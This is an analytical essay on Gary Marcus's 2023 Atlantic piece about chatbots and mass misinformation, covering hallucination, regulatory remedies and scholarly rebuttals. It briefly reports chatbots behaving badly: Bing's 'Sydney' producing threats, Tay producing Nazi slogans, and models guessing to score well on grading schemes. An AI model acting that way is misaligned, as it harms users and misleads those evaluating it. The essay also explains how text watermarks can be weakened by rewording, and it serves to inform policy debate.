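# Gary Marcus's "Why Are We Letting the AI Crisis Just Happen?" (The Atlantic, March 2023)

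## What the essay argues

*Why Are We Letting the AI Crisis Just Happen?* is an essay by the American cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, published in The Atlantic in March 2023. Marcus warns that technology companies were releasing chatbots with known defects, and that propagandists would use the same technology to produce so much false text that democracies might not withstand it. He foresees an "information-sphere disaster, in which bad actors weaponize large language models", the systems behind chatbots.

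Marcus is a professor emeritus of psychology and neural science at New York University. Early in his career, he studied why children say "breaked" and "goed", and he later founded a machine-learning company that Uber bought in 2016. Since at least 2001, he has argued that the most popular kinds of neural network, the loosely brain-like programs behind most current AI, lack something that human minds have.

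The essay appeared in March 2023. OpenAI had released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and Marcus calls it the fastest-growing online application ever. Microsoft had rebuilt its search engine, Bing, around a similar system. Two weeks before ChatGPT's release, Meta had put out a public demonstration of a similar model, Galactica, as VentureBeat's *What Meta learned from Galactica* recounts. *What the AI Community Can Learn from the Galactica Incident* reports that Galactica learned from 48 million scientific articles. Meta withdrew the demonstration within two or three days (accounts differ) amid complaints that it could produce false or misleading articles.

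The essay appeared just before OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, though later accounts often place it after. Marcus calls GPT-4 "reportedly soon-to-arrive" and dates the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank, which regulators closed on Friday 10 March, to "this weekend", so the essay must have appeared on Sunday the 12th or, more likely, Monday the 13th. He discusses Bing at some length, focusing on the false text it will write, but leaves out the "Sydney" conversations of February 2023, in which its chatbot produced threats and declarations of love.

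### How a language model comes to write falsehoods

A large language model learns from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, often billions of them, until it assigns high probabilities to the words that people actually wrote. Given an opening, the trained model computes a probability for each possible next word or piece of a word, picks one of the more likely candidates, adds it to the text and repeats the process. This basic process doesn't check whether the finished sentence is true.

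Marcus had made this point a few months earlier in Scientific American's *AI Platforms like ChatGPT Are Easy to Use but Also Potentially Dangerous*. He wrote that language models are models of how people use words, not of how the world works. They are often right because language often mirrors the world. When it doesn't, the model writes just as fluently but hallucinates, meaning that it states something false as if it were fact, without anyone intending it to.

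Marcus illustrates the mechanism he has in mind in a later piece, *Why DO large language models hallucinate?* His example is an AI-written biography that wrongly called the comic actor Harry Shearer, who was born in Los Angeles, British. Marcus compares such text to a form with blanks, in which a person is a [nationality] [profession] known for [work]. The model filled in the work correctly because Shearer's name appears so often beside *This Is Spinal Tap*. But words for entertainers also appear very often beside "British", so, on Marcus's account, "British actor" was a likely continuation.

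### Aunt Esther and Elon Musk

Marcus writes that neural networks tend to overgeneralise. A network told that his aunt Esther had won the lottery might conclude that all aunts had. He says he described the problem in 2001.

The joke is based on a real experiment. In *The Algebraic Mind* (2001), Marcus trained a small network on descriptions of 16 people, and then on one new fact, that Aunt Esther had won the lottery. The network learned the fact, but it also predicted that 11 of the other 15 people had won.

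This happens because such a network keeps no separate record for each person. All its facts share one set of connections, and people with similar traits activate many of the same internal units, so strengthening the path from Esther to the lottery strengthens it for everyone who resembles her. The pioneers of these networks considered this a merit. Marcus quotes their observation that a network that learns that chimpanzees like onions will automatically raise its estimate that gorillas do. People can tell that this kind of inference is sensible for apes but not for lottery winners, so nobody who hears that Esther won assumes that Aunt Elaine did too.

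Twenty-two years later, Marcus applied the idea to Galactica, which had reportedly generated the claim that Elon Musk died in a Tesla crash in 2018. Someone else had died in a Tesla that year. Marcus suggested that the model transferred a fact about that person to Musk because the two shared some attributes, including a connection to Tesla.

This is a conjecture. Marcus could see a sentence that Galactica had produced but not how Galactica produced it, so he hedges, adding that the error is telling whatever its cause. The 2001 experiment is also a weaker guide to Galactica than it first appears, because Marcus gave his network the new fact by itself, after the rest of its training. He reports in the book that other researchers fixed a similar fault in a network that had trouble with flightless penguins. They mixed the new facts with the old, rehearsing all 56 other facts each time they repeated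 the penguin fact. Marcus reasonably dismissed this as a theory of human learning, since people don't review everything they know whenever they learn something new. But the training of a language model looks a good deal like this mixing. Marcus also confines the book's criticism to multilayer perceptrons, a simple layered design, and explicitly leaves open what designs not yet proposed might do.

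Later research gives the conjecture some indirect support. *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2024) treats one type of hallucination as overgeneralisation, and reports that the error rate rises as one pattern comes to dominate another in the training data. A follow-up, *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (2025), hypothesises that popular knowledge suppresses less popular knowledge. In both accounts a common pattern suppresses a rare fact, whereas in the lottery case one odd fact was applied to many people. If overgeneralisation did cause the false claim that Musk had died, suppression seems the better description, because far more text connects Tesla with Musk than with any crash victim.

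Other explanations of hallucination need not exclude Marcus's. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that false statements arise from ordinary statistical error wherever a model cannot tell them from true ones, and persist because of how developers grade models. Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10 per cent chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing, so a model optimised for such tests will guess. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) presents this account alongside two others: a proof that no language model can be free of hallucination on every possible input, and evidence that human raters, whose judgments shape a model's later training, prefer answers that agree with them. It also cites work showing that models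 carry usable internal signals of their own uncertainty, which is hard to reconcile with Marcus's view that they have only word patterns to go on. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) lists overshadowing as one of several causes.

### From flawed chatbots to the 2024 elections

The rest of Marcus's argument depends only on the observation that these systems write fluent falsehoods. He begins with the companies, which he says went ahead even though researchers had documented the defects for years, with little openness and often without enough vetting. Others had said the same when Galactica appeared. The blog AI Weirdness got the model to list medical uses of Bigfoot's toenail clippings that American regulators had supposedly approved, and said researchers had been warning about its flaws for years. The Conversation's *The Galactica AI model was trained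 on scientific knowledge* added that an influential paper on these risks had prompted Google to fire one of its authors in 2020.

Next come falsehoods on demand. Galactica would write scientific-looking articles that cited studies nobody had conducted. Bing, at a user's prompting, supplied a detailed account of the advanced civilisation of the dinosaurs. Another user got it to write that OpenAI and GPT-5, a model that did not then exist, had played a part in the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank. (Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, had replied to such examples that Galactica would make misinformation no easier to spread than it already was.)

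The text also costs almost nothing to produce. Marcus had given figures for this in *AI's Jurassic Park moment*, a December 2022 post that he adapted into the Scientific American article. He wrote that Russian troll farms, offices whose staff post under false identities, spent more than a million dollars a month during the 2016 American election, whereas anyone could now own a custom-made language model for less than $500,000. The comparison slightly favors his case, because the Russian figure is the running cost of a whole operation and the other is the price of a writing tool. Cheap models reduce the cost of writing lies, but not necessarily the cost of getting people to read them.

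Marcus then asks what a state-backed troll farm might do with its own model and many bots, automated accounts that pass for people. It could spread disinformation, false or misleading content meant to deceive, without having to convince anybody of anything in particular. He points to a Russian method, which the research organisation RAND named the "Firehose of Falsehood" in 2016, that relies on volume to make people unsure what to trust. Marcus expects an automated version to push people in echo chambers, who already hear mostly their own side, further towards extremes and to leave a general distrust that authoritarians could use.

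Marcus's chain of consequences ends with the 2024 elections, which he says could be unlike anything seen before. He was blunter on 5 April in Marketplace's *Without AI regulation, the "information apocalypse" looms, expert says* (2023), worrying that digital manipulation would make the 2024 election a "train wreck". In December, when the Atlantic editor Damon Beres asked him how the essay had aged, he still thought an effect on the elections was "a very reasonable expectation" (Beres, 2023, *AI's 'Fog of War'*). The essay closes with three tentative remedies: hidden watermarks in machine-written text, penalties for mass misinformation, and a new kind of AI that could detect falsehoods.

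Marcus's evidence gets weaker as the essay goes on. He cites documented cases of companies releasing AI systems hastily and of those systems writing false text on request. For his claims about troll farms, echo chambers and elections, he relies on Russia's past use of troll farms and an inference from the price of the technology.

### Error and deceit

The chain also shifts from machines that make unintended errors to people who lie on purpose. Marcus draws this distinction himself in *Deconstructing Geoffrey Hinton’s weakest argument*, where he insists that "wholesale unintentional fabrication" is not the same as lying or spinning facts for political gain. His critics Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) also separate the two in *Misinformation reloaded?*. They place his December 2022 post under the fear that ill-intentioned people will mass-produce falsehoods, and list the fear of involuntary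 error separately.

Sorting the essay's cases by who wanted the falsehood shows how mixed they are.

| Case in the essay | Who wanted false text? | What it supports |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Galactica on Musk's death | Nobody, on Marcus's reading | Models make things up by accident |
| Galactica's fake studies; Bing on dinosaurs and on the bank | The users who asked for it | Models will write falsehoods on request |
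| The far-right social network Gab, whose chief executive said it was building AI tools to "uphold a Christian worldview" | Unclear; the aim was ideological | Political groups want models of their own |
| Clarkesworld, a science-fiction publisher that stopped taking submissions because AI-written stories were swamping it | Nobody; the stories were fiction | Cheap text can overwhelm a small institution |

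The science fiction magazine Clarkesworld stands out among the essay's examples. It is the clearest case of a flood of AI-generated text that had already happened, and the people who sent the submissions wanted to get rich quick.

Even a model that never hallucinated would write five hundred posts falsely announcing that a polling station had closed if a propagandist asked for them, unless its makers had trained it to refuse. It might write them better, because an accurate model can surround one lie with the right street names and opening hours. Hallucination therefore has little bearing on whether the propaganda forecast is sound. More accurate models would reduce the worry about accidental falsehoods, but the worry about deliberate ones would remain or grow.

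In Scientific American, Marcus argues that because these systems cannot check the truth of their output, people can easily automate them to produce misinformation. The argument has some merit, since a system that could recognise a lie might decline to write it. But declining is a separate ability that developers have to train in, and a government with its own model can leave it out.

Marcus makes the other link when he remarks that, for propagandists, the unreliability of language models is "not an obstacle, but a virtue". He describes a test by the independent researcher Shawn Oakley, who asked ChatGPT to write about vaccines "in the style of disinformation". The reply cited a nonexistent study in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* that supposedly found the COVID-19 vaccine effective in about 2 people out of 100. The invention saved Oakley some work, but he had asked for disinformation,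 and a more accurate model could have invented the same study on request. The example shows that unreliability does not hinder propagandists, but "virtue" is too strong a word for it. In the December post, Marcus had said the core of the threat was that the systems are unreliable, easy to automate and almost free to run. The last two points alone could support his propaganda forecast.

The complaint about vetting ties the two halves of the essay together. A company that tested a chatbot properly before release would check both for errors it makes on its own and for falsehoods it will write on request. Marcus's examples of both are fair evidence that Meta and Microsoft had not checked carefully enough.

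Simon, Altay and Mercier "do not see a clear route" from the mistakes of well-intentioned users to a significant risk for society. Marcus gave one possible example, though in the December post. Users of Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer one another's questions, had filled it with ChatGPT's answers, which looked plausible but were too often wrong. Few of these users probably meant any harm, but the site's managers judged the damage substantial and temporarily banned such answers.

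## What Marcus asked governments to do, and what followed

Marcus spends far more of the essay on the danger than on what to do about it. Near the end, he offers three remedies in a few sentences each, and none was ready to use in March 2023.

The first is a watermark in machine-written text. In one common design, before the model picks each word, the software uses a secret key and the words just before it to sort the vocabulary into two halves, then makes the words in one half slightly more likely. Readers don't notice the change, but anyone with the key can count how many words come from the favoured half. In an ordinary passage of 200 words, about 100 would, give or take 7 or so, and a passage with 150 almost certainly came from the watermarked model. But somebody has to switch the watermark on, and Marcus concedes that bad actors can use models without one. They can also ask a second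 model to reword the text, which weakens the pattern.

Marcus's second idea is to penalise people who produce misinformation on a very large scale. He notes that Americans can mostly lie without legal consequence, except in situations such as testifying under oath, and that the country's founders did not foresee a troll farm that could put out a billion falsehoods in a day. "We may need new laws," he writes, without saying what they would contain. Any such law would have to comply with the First Amendment. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a federal law against lying about military medals, and most of the justices rejected the view that a statement loses constitutional protection just because it is false. A law aimed at volume might fare better in court than one aimed at lying, but it would need a threshold, and prosecutors would have to find whoever ran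 the bots, who could well be in another country.

The third remedy is an AI that detects misinformation. Marcus thought language models were poorly suited to this because they don't keep a record of where their information came from and can't directly check what they write. He wanted systems built around reasoning and explicit knowledge. No such system was available, and he admitted that the approach had gone out of fashion.

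### The pause essay and the pause letter

Marcus had asked for much more a few weeks earlier. In February, he and the Canadian member of parliament Michelle Rempel Garner published *Is it time to hit the pause button on AI?*, an essay about Bing's chatbot, including the "Sydney" episodes that he left out of the Atlantic piece. They point out that disturbing incidents had occurred months before Microsoft's public launch. They would pause large-scale deployment, such as giving an open-ended chatbot to hundreds of millions of people, until governments had a framework for judging safety, but would let controlled research continue. They reject both leaving the companies alone and the outright ban on research that the psychologist Geoffrey Miller had proposed.

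Their model is the drug trial, in which a company tests a medicine on a few people and moves to larger groups only after regulators accept the evidence so far. They cite thalidomide, the sedative that caused severe birth defects, as an example of the harm loose oversight allows. The example suits their purpose because an American regulator kept the drug off the market while Canada approved it. The analogy is weaker for misinformation. A drug trial follows identifiable patients and counts outcomes that doctors agreed on beforehand. A chatbot might cause no harm in a trial with ten thousand volunteers and still help a propagandist later, because no trial would enrol propagandists.

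The Future of Life Institute then published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), known as the pause letter, which was dated 22 March and officially released on the 29th. It called on laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not. The signatories also wanted outside audits, watermarking, new regulators and liability for harm that AI causes. By 5 May the letter had 27,565 signatures, including Marcus's.

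The letter's main demand was a halt to training, which is closer to research, whereas Marcus wanted to hold back deployment. He later wrote, in *Scientists, Governments, and Corporations Urgently Need to Work Together*, that he had endorsed the letter "despite expressing some concerns about the details". That spring he also conceded that he didn't expect a pause to make much difference and had signed mostly to stand with other critics of AI. Speaking to Marketplace, he defended the idea of a pause by noting that biologists had voluntarily held off from cloning and from some heritable changes to human genes, but no leading AI laboratory paused. The linguist Emily Bender, also a critic of language models, told the same programme that she agreed with some of the letter's policies but objected to its "unhinged AI hype" about superhuman machines.

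Signing also exposed Marcus to a charge of inconsistency, because he had spent years arguing that language models were overrated and unreliable, and now he wanted governments to restrain them. He replied in *AI risk ≠ AGI risk* that the harm a system can do depends less on its intelligence than on its power, which often comes down to what it has access to. He writes that a single idiot with the nuclear codes could in principle destroy the world. His immediate worry was "MAI risk", from mediocre AI that is unreliable but widely used and increasingly connected to other software, rather than the risk of artificial general intelligence (AGI) escaping human control. One company, for example, had just raised $350 million to let language models operate practically any program.

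This answers the charge of inconsistency, just as there is nothing inconsistent in saying that a bad driver is more dangerous in a lorry than on a bicycle. But the argument applies better to accidents than to propaganda, since a troll farm could use a reliable model too.

### An agency, then a licence

At the TED conference in April, Marcus ended his talk, *The urgent risks of runaway AI* (2023), by calling for a global nonprofit body to regulate the technology. He made the same proposal in The Economist with Anka Reuel, a doctoral student in computer science at Stanford. *The world needs an international agency for artificial intelligence* opens with a list of risks, from cybercrime to a "tsunami of misinformation" threatening the 2024 election. Marcus and Reuel wanted governments, technology companies, nonprofits and academics to back an International Agency for AI that would look for technical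 and political solutions.

Marcus's practical argument for an international AI agency was that companies would benefit too. He told Marketplace that within a week Italy had banned ChatGPT and Britain had said it would have no central AI regulator, and that no company wants to obey hundreds of different national laws. The libertarian Reason Foundation's *An international AI regulatory agency would threaten free speech, politicize AI* argues against such an agency because a government with such powers could monitor how people use AI and punish unapproved uses. This objection is especially strong against an agency meant to deal with misinformation, since someone there would have to decide what counts as misinformation.

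On 16 May Marcus testified before a Senate subcommittee beside Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Christina Montgomery of IBM. Senator Richard Blumenthal opened the hearing by playing a clone of his own voice reading remarks that ChatGPT had written. Marcus supplied a news story written by GPT-4 in which aliens controlled the Senate. He asked for independent review of AI systems before release. The appendix to his testimony lists the Atlantic essay but misdates it to May.

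The Senate Judiciary Committee's official record, *Oversight of A.I* (2024), contains a less fanciful example. Senator Amy Klobuchar and her staff had asked ChatGPT for a tweet telling voters where to go when a polling place in Bloomington, Minnesota, had long queues. The tweet sent them to 1234 Elm Street, an address ChatGPT had made up. Altman replied that OpenAI's models refuse some requests and that the company could detect a user who was generating such tweets in bulk. Those measures may work for OpenAI's own service, but they don't affect a model that a propagandist runs privately.

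Senator Lindsey Graham then asked about Section 230, the American law that generally protects internet companies from lawsuits over what their users post. Marcus answered that there is a "fundamental distinction between reproducing content and generating content". A chatbot composes its own text rather than carrying what a user wrote, so the legal protection given to social networks is a poor fit for the chatbot's maker. Altman agreed that Section 230 was the wrong framework. Both men told Graham they favoured a new agency, and Altman said the tools should need a licence, which the agency could take away. Montgomery said IBM did not want a new agency.

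Four weeks later Marcus answered the senators' written questions. His answers, *Replies to Senate Queries* (2023), contain his fullest list of demands, which goes well beyond what he asked for in the Atlantic essay.

| Subject | Atlantic essay, March 2023 | Replies to senators, June 2023 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Marking machine-made content | Watermarks, with a warning that bad actors can avoid them | Compulsory watermarks and licences for all deployed generative AI, so that harm can be traced |
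| Falsehood on a mass scale | Perhaps new laws to penalise it | Liability for companies whose tools others use to produce it |
| A different kind of AI | Systems that detect misinformation | Public funding for systems that can reason about human values |
| Checks before release | A complaint about poor vetting, but no scheme | A compulsory safety case that outside experts evaluate |
| New institutions | None | A national agency and a global one |

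A safety case is a documented argument, made before release, that a product is safe enough to use. Marcus modeled his proposal on the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines in the United States. Small research releases would need little more than registration, but examiners could demand more data and safeguards before a large release.

The change on liability matters most for propaganda. Marcus proposed holding the liar liable, but the liar may be anonymous and abroad. Under the proposals in the replies, liability would fall on the company that made the tool, which has an address, lawyers and money. This would make enforcement somewhat easier, but only where the liar has used a company's product.

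Altman's enthusiasm for licences made many people suspicious. In *Controlling AI*, Marcus (2023), who had sat three feet away from Altman, judged him at least partly sincere but thought his sincerity was irrelevant. Marcus feared regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules that govern it, and wanted independent scientists present when governments met the companies. Later that year, he noted that the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, among others, had publicly supported safety review before deployment, auditing, licensing and international governance.

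By December 2023 Marcus wanted an AI office in the US Cabinet, though he told Beres he doubted Washington was willing to create one. He wanted scientists to decide which models were dangerous enough to need the strictest rules, and to revise the criterion as the technology changed, because senators lacked the training and their procedures were too slow. Marcus said President Biden's executive order on AI, issued that October, "doesn't really have teeth". Donald Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025.

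Marcus's book *Taming Silicon Valley*, which MIT Press published in September 2024, expands these demands into a broader case against the industry. In an interview, Hendrix (2024), *Gary Marcus Wants to Tame Silicon Valley*, he compared AI companies to factories that once dumped chemicals in the water and left society to deal with them. Economists call such harms negative externalities. His example of the industry's decline is Microsoft, which withdrew its chatbot Tay in 2016 within hours after it produced Nazi slogans, but in 2023 patched its chatbot Sydney and kept it running.

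### Labels, penalties and machine fact-checkers

Labelling has been the most successful of Marcus's proposals. Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies to mark what their systems generate, including text, in a form that software can detect, and requires those who publish deepfakes to disclose them. *AI labels become compulsory on authentic-looking content under EU rules* (Constantin, 2026) gives 2 August 2026 as the starting date, and *EU AI Act Article 50 transparency rules enter force* (Daws, 2026) reported the next day that the rules applied. BriefTea's *EU forces AI firms to label synthetic content from today* dates the marking duty to 2 December, most likely because systems already on the market had until then to comply. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) reports that Anthropic set out in August how it would mark text from its Claude models.

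China acted earlier, and since September 2025 has required visible labels on many kinds of AI-made content and hidden labels in the file's metadata. Platforms must check for the hidden labels. California's AI Transparency Act, which legislators scheduled to take effect on 2 August 2026, requires large providers to put hidden marks in images, video and audio and to offer a free detection tool. It does not require marks in text, the medium Marcus was writing about.

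These laws will help people identify AI output from companies that obey them. They don't remove the weakness Marcus saw in 2023, and anyone can strip the metadata from a file.

Penalties have done much worse in the courts. In August 2025 a federal judge, John Mendez, struck down two California laws against deceptive election content. One required large platforms to block or label it, and he found that this conflicted with Section 230. The other restricted people from distributing it around elections, and he held that it violated the First Amendment. One plaintiff, Christopher Kohls, had made a parody advertisement that imitated Kamala Harris's voice. In January 2025 another federal judge, in Minnesota, declined to suspend a similar law but did not decide whether it was constitutional.

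Neither state had tried what Marcus suggested. Their laws concern the content of particular videos, recordings and images, whereas he wanted to punish people for spreading falsehoods in large volumes. The California rulings still make his proposal less likely to be upheld, because a court that protects a fake video of a candidate is unlikely to let the state punish ordinary written falsehoods just because there are many of them.

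Machine fact-checkers, the third remedy, now exist. In *Long-form factuality in large language models* (2024), Google DeepMind researchers had a language model split an answer into single claims, run web searches on each and judge whether the results supported it. On about 16,000 claims, the system agreed with human raters 72 per cent of the time. When the researchers examined 100 of the disagreements, they judged the machine right in 76. So a language model with a search engine can do much of the checking that Marcus thought would need a different kind of AI. However, its judgments depend on the search results, so a propagandist who fills the web with false articles can mislead it.

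### Review before release

No one has created an international agency of the kind Marcus and Reuel proposed. The nearest thing is a scientific panel on AI that the UN General Assembly set up in 2025. The panel can assess evidence but cannot inspect or license anyone.

In the United States, review before release remains voluntary. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body, tests advanced models by agreement with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Marcus had asked for a regulator that could refuse permission to release a model, which the center cannot do.

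By 2026 Marcus had grown warier of compulsory approval. In *The U.S. has 1,200 AI bills and no good test*, a Fortune article from May, Sonnenfeld, Marcus and Henriques (2026) count more than 1,200 AI bills in state legislatures in 2025, of which just under 150 became law. Marcus explained in *US AI policy is a clumsy mess* that they mainly wanted to offer a framework, not to favour one bill over another. They would first replace the word "AI" in a bill with "software" and ask whether existing law already covers the harm. If it doesn't, they would weigh the bill's effects on harm, national security, innovation and competition, and then examine its design.

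Sonnenfeld and colleagues credit Marcus with proposing an FDA-like system to the Senate in 2023. The White House was reportedly considering the idea after Anthropic withheld a model with dangerous hacking abilities. They find that mandatory approval of the most advanced models, in the form under discussion, fails three of the four design tests. It would apply when a company releases a model, but most harm arises when people use one. People could also turn to freely available models instead, and no federal agency has the expertise to evaluate the models. They add that the cost would protect the four or five companies that could afford it, which is close to the regulatory capture Marcus feared in 2023.

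The essay's objection to watermarks, that some models are freely available, also applies to licensing. It is strongest for propaganda, because propagandists need only an adequate model and have every reason to avoid a regulated one. Marcus still supports some form of review. The three authors say that a narrower scheme would pass if it tested models for help with cyberattacks and with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, a list that omits misinformation. They leave election deepfakes to the states and say the harm clearly justifies laws against them, but none of their tests covers whether such a law would survive a First Amendment challenge.

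## The case that cheaper falsehood changes little, and Marcus's reply

In the essay, Marcus reports Yann LeCun's objection that Galactica would make misinformation no easier to spread. LeCun also pointed out that earlier fears about the misuse of language models had largely not come true, as Andrew Ng recounts in *What the AI Community Can Learn from the Galactica Incident*.

Marcus's answer relies on Galactica's false claim that Elon Musk had died, but that example doesn't meet LeCun's objection. LeCun was talking about people who want to spread a falsehood, and on Marcus's own reading, nobody asked Galactica for this one. Anyone who wants to announce Musk's death can type the sentence in a few seconds. Only the argument from scale addresses deliberate misuse, because someone with a model can produce a million variations on a lie overnight. LeCun's objection then becomes a question about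 what the extra variations accomplish.

### Writing was already cheap

About a week before the essay appeared, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that cheaper falsehoods accomplish very little. Meta had just offered its language model LLaMA to approved researchers, and someone leaked it within days. Many experts feared an explosion of scams and disinformation. In *The LLaMA is out of the bag*, published in AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor reply that slightly weaker models, such as GPT-J, had been available to anyone for years, yet the two knew of no documented malicious use outside a research study.

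Narayanan and Kapoor doubted that such use was going on unnoticed, because other kinds of misuse had come to light quickly. Students had cheated, the news site CNET had published faulty investment advice, and machine-written submissions had overrun a question-and-answer site and a science fiction magazine (evidently Stack Overflow and Clarkesworld). Marcus treats the last two as early signs of the flood, but they thought the people responsible in these cases wanted to save time or make money.

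Narayanan and Kapoor's explanation, which they credit to Seth Lazar, is that the cost of producing lies doesn't limit influence operations, the organised and usually covert efforts to shape what a public believes. Narayanan told Vox that July that "the bottleneck for bad actors isn't generating misinformation" but distributing it and persuading people. LeCun (2023) quoted the line approvingly two days later. Narayanan and Kapoor had warned that companies with closed models gain from alarm about open ones, while LeCun's employer, which was giving its models away, stood to gain from less alarm.

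Whether they are right depends partly on how much of a propagandist's budget goes to writing and how much to finding an audience. Free writing would save nine-tenths of the money if that is writing's share, but only a tenth if the proportions are reversed. Marcus's figure for Russian troll farms doesn't separate the two, and the same employees may well have done both jobs.

Parts of the post are weak. Narayanan and Kapoor compared disinformation to spam, citing a paper in which Cormac Herley argues that Nigerian scammers make their emails implausible on purpose so that only gullible people reply. Jenna Burrell, who had done years of fieldwork on the subject, objected that the scammers' stories had become more plausible over time, and Narayanan and Kapoor added a note accepting her criticism. Their colleague Matt Salganik asked whether malicious use might simply be harder to detect than cheating.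 They answered that software can recognise machine-written text fairly well in bulk, and that evading it might cost more than writing by hand. Their answer was a guess, but their case depended on it, because the lack of observed malicious use is weak evidence if nobody could have detected it.

Still, they proposed a test. If reports of malicious use remained absent in the months after the leak, people should rethink the risk. They named Marcus as someone who would no doubt have important counterarguments, but wrote that "ultimately we should defer to the evidence". (They later examined 78 cases of AI use in elections.)

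Narayanan and Kapoor also made a large concession in their notes on further reading, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published with the post. A personalised conversation can persuade people much better than a single message sent to everyone, and they thought language models' ability to hold such conversations was probably the biggest threat from the technology, for both disinformation and fraud. Narayanan told Vox that the bottleneck was distribution and persuasion, and that AI hadn't made either easier. That may have been true in July 2023, but by his own account persuasion was the part most likely to change.

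### Made, seen and believed

Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier developed the objection in *Misinformation reloaded?*, which criticizes, among others, a December 2022 post by Marcus that Communications of the ACM had republished. In *Don't Panic (Yet)* (2025), Simon and Altay again cite Marcus for the argument that AI will increase the quantity of misinformation. They break the argument into three premises: that AI helps people produce falsehoods more than it helps them produce reliable information, that the falsehoods reach an audience, and that they persuade it.

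Simon and Altay grant the first premise for the sake of argument and call the second the main bottleneck. People have a fixed amount of attention, and during an election they already face far more messages than they can read. The 2023 paper adds that demand, more than supply, determines how much misinformation people consume. False stories are plentiful and free, yet the average internet user sees few of them. A small group of strong partisans and people who distrust institutions seeks them out. Conspiracy theories are about as easy to find in one country as in another, but they are more popular where there is more corruption.

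The three authors also estimate roughly that, because people read so much more reliable news than misinformation, AI would have to increase the appeal of misinformation 20 to 100 times as much as that of reliable news before misinformation became most of what they read. Someone who reads 50 reliable articles for every false one would still read mostly reliable articles if the false ones became twice as appealing.

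This argument is about averages, and it works less well for data voids, subjects on which little information circulates. Simon and Altay accept that AI-made content could matter more there. One example is a false report that a particular polling station has closed, since few news outlets would be covering that station. The 2023 paper also relies mostly on evidence from rich democracies with competitive media, and it doesn't rule out worse effects elsewhere.

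Simon and Altay dispute the third premise by citing research on political campaigns, which spend heavily on persuasion and measure the results. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 40 field experiments on campaign contact and advertising in American general elections. They estimated that the average effect on candidate choice was zero. The average effect was also zero in nine further experiments they ran themselves.

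The largest experiment they discuss is reported in Aggarwal, Allen and colleagues' *A 2 million-person, campaign-wide field experiment* (2023). It tested an $8.9 million social media campaign against Donald Trump and for Joe Biden in five battleground states during the 2020 presidential race. Over eight months, 1,711,547 persuadable voters saw an average of 754 ads each. The campaign had no detectable average effect on turnout. Turnout rose by 0.4 percentage points among people whom a statistical model classed as leaning towards Biden. It fell by 0.3 points among Trump leaners, but that estimate was no larger than its standard error.

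The campaign spent about $5.20 on each voter, or seven-tenths of a cent per ad. A language model could have reduced the cost of writing the ads but not the price of showing them, which illustrates the bottleneck argument. Bots, however, can post without buying advertising space. The experiment is also weaker evidence about changing minds than its size suggests, because ballots are secret and its main outcome was whether people voted, as shown in public records.

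A small average effect can also hide larger effects on particular groups. *Targeted digital voter suppression efforts likely decrease voter turnout* criticizes the research in general for mostly reporting averages when campaigns choose their targets. Someone trying to stop a few thousand people from voting doesn't need to influence the whole electorate. The criticism is fair, but it supports a worry about precise targeting, whereas Marcus had warned about the volume of falsehood.

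More importantly, the "firehose" propaganda Marcus feared is meant to spread doubt rather than to persuade, and experiments on campaign advertising hardly test this. Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues come closest in *The effects of political advertising on Facebook and Instagram*. They removed political ads from people's feeds for six weeks before the 2020 election and found no effect on the election's perceived legitimacy, polarisation or turnout. But they studied open advertising rather than a covert effort to spread confusion.

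Simon and Altay answer the flooding argument directly. They argue that most people get their news from a few sources they already trust, so they have little reason to be confused by strangers' posts, however many there are. People trust a poor video from the BBC more than a flawless one from an unknown account, and if fakes multiply, they may rely on trusted sources even more. Simon and Altay also report one small German experiment that found evidence against this. Seeing deepfakes made people find all media less credible, even after the researchers told them the content was fake.

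Simon and Altay cite a meta-analysis of more than 194,000 participants in 40 countries, which found that people are good at spotting false news but too sceptical of true news. They rightly take this as evidence that people are hard to persuade. But the finding also supports Marcus more than they acknowledge, because a propagandist who only wanted people to doubt accurate reporting would be reinforcing an error people already make.

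The 2023 paper mentions the threat that Narayanan and Kapoor ranked highest, chatbots that befriend people and then feed them misinformation, only in a footnote, as something "entirely speculative". By 2025 Simon and Altay discuss it at length. They argue that people rarely adopt the politics even of their romantic partners, so a chatbot companion is unlikely to change their views. I don't think the comparison shows that this holds for every chatbot. Partners tend to agree from the start and have more to their relationship than changing each other's politics, while a propagandist could build a chatbot for that purpose alone. Experiments on persuasion by chatbots are better evidence than the analogy.

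### Chaos, and the owners of chatbots

Marcus returned to the subject in The Atlantic in January 2026, in an article written with Damon Beres. He excerpted a passage from it in *The (possibly) coming AI backlash and information warfare*. In that passage, they call disinformation a tremendous weapon, more because of "its ability to sow chaos" than because it can convince people. They fear that citizens will stop trusting much of what they read and see, and that wars will start or escalate on false pretexts.

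The firehose argument was in both the 2022 post and the 2023 essay, so it wasn't invented later to escape the evidence on persuasion. But the essay's predictions about extremism and the 2024 elections require some people to change their opinions or behaviour. A forecast of chaos is easier to defend and harder to test, because trust in the media and government was already falling for many reasons. In the passages they and others have excerpted, neither Marcus nor Beres says how large a further fall would count as caused by AI.

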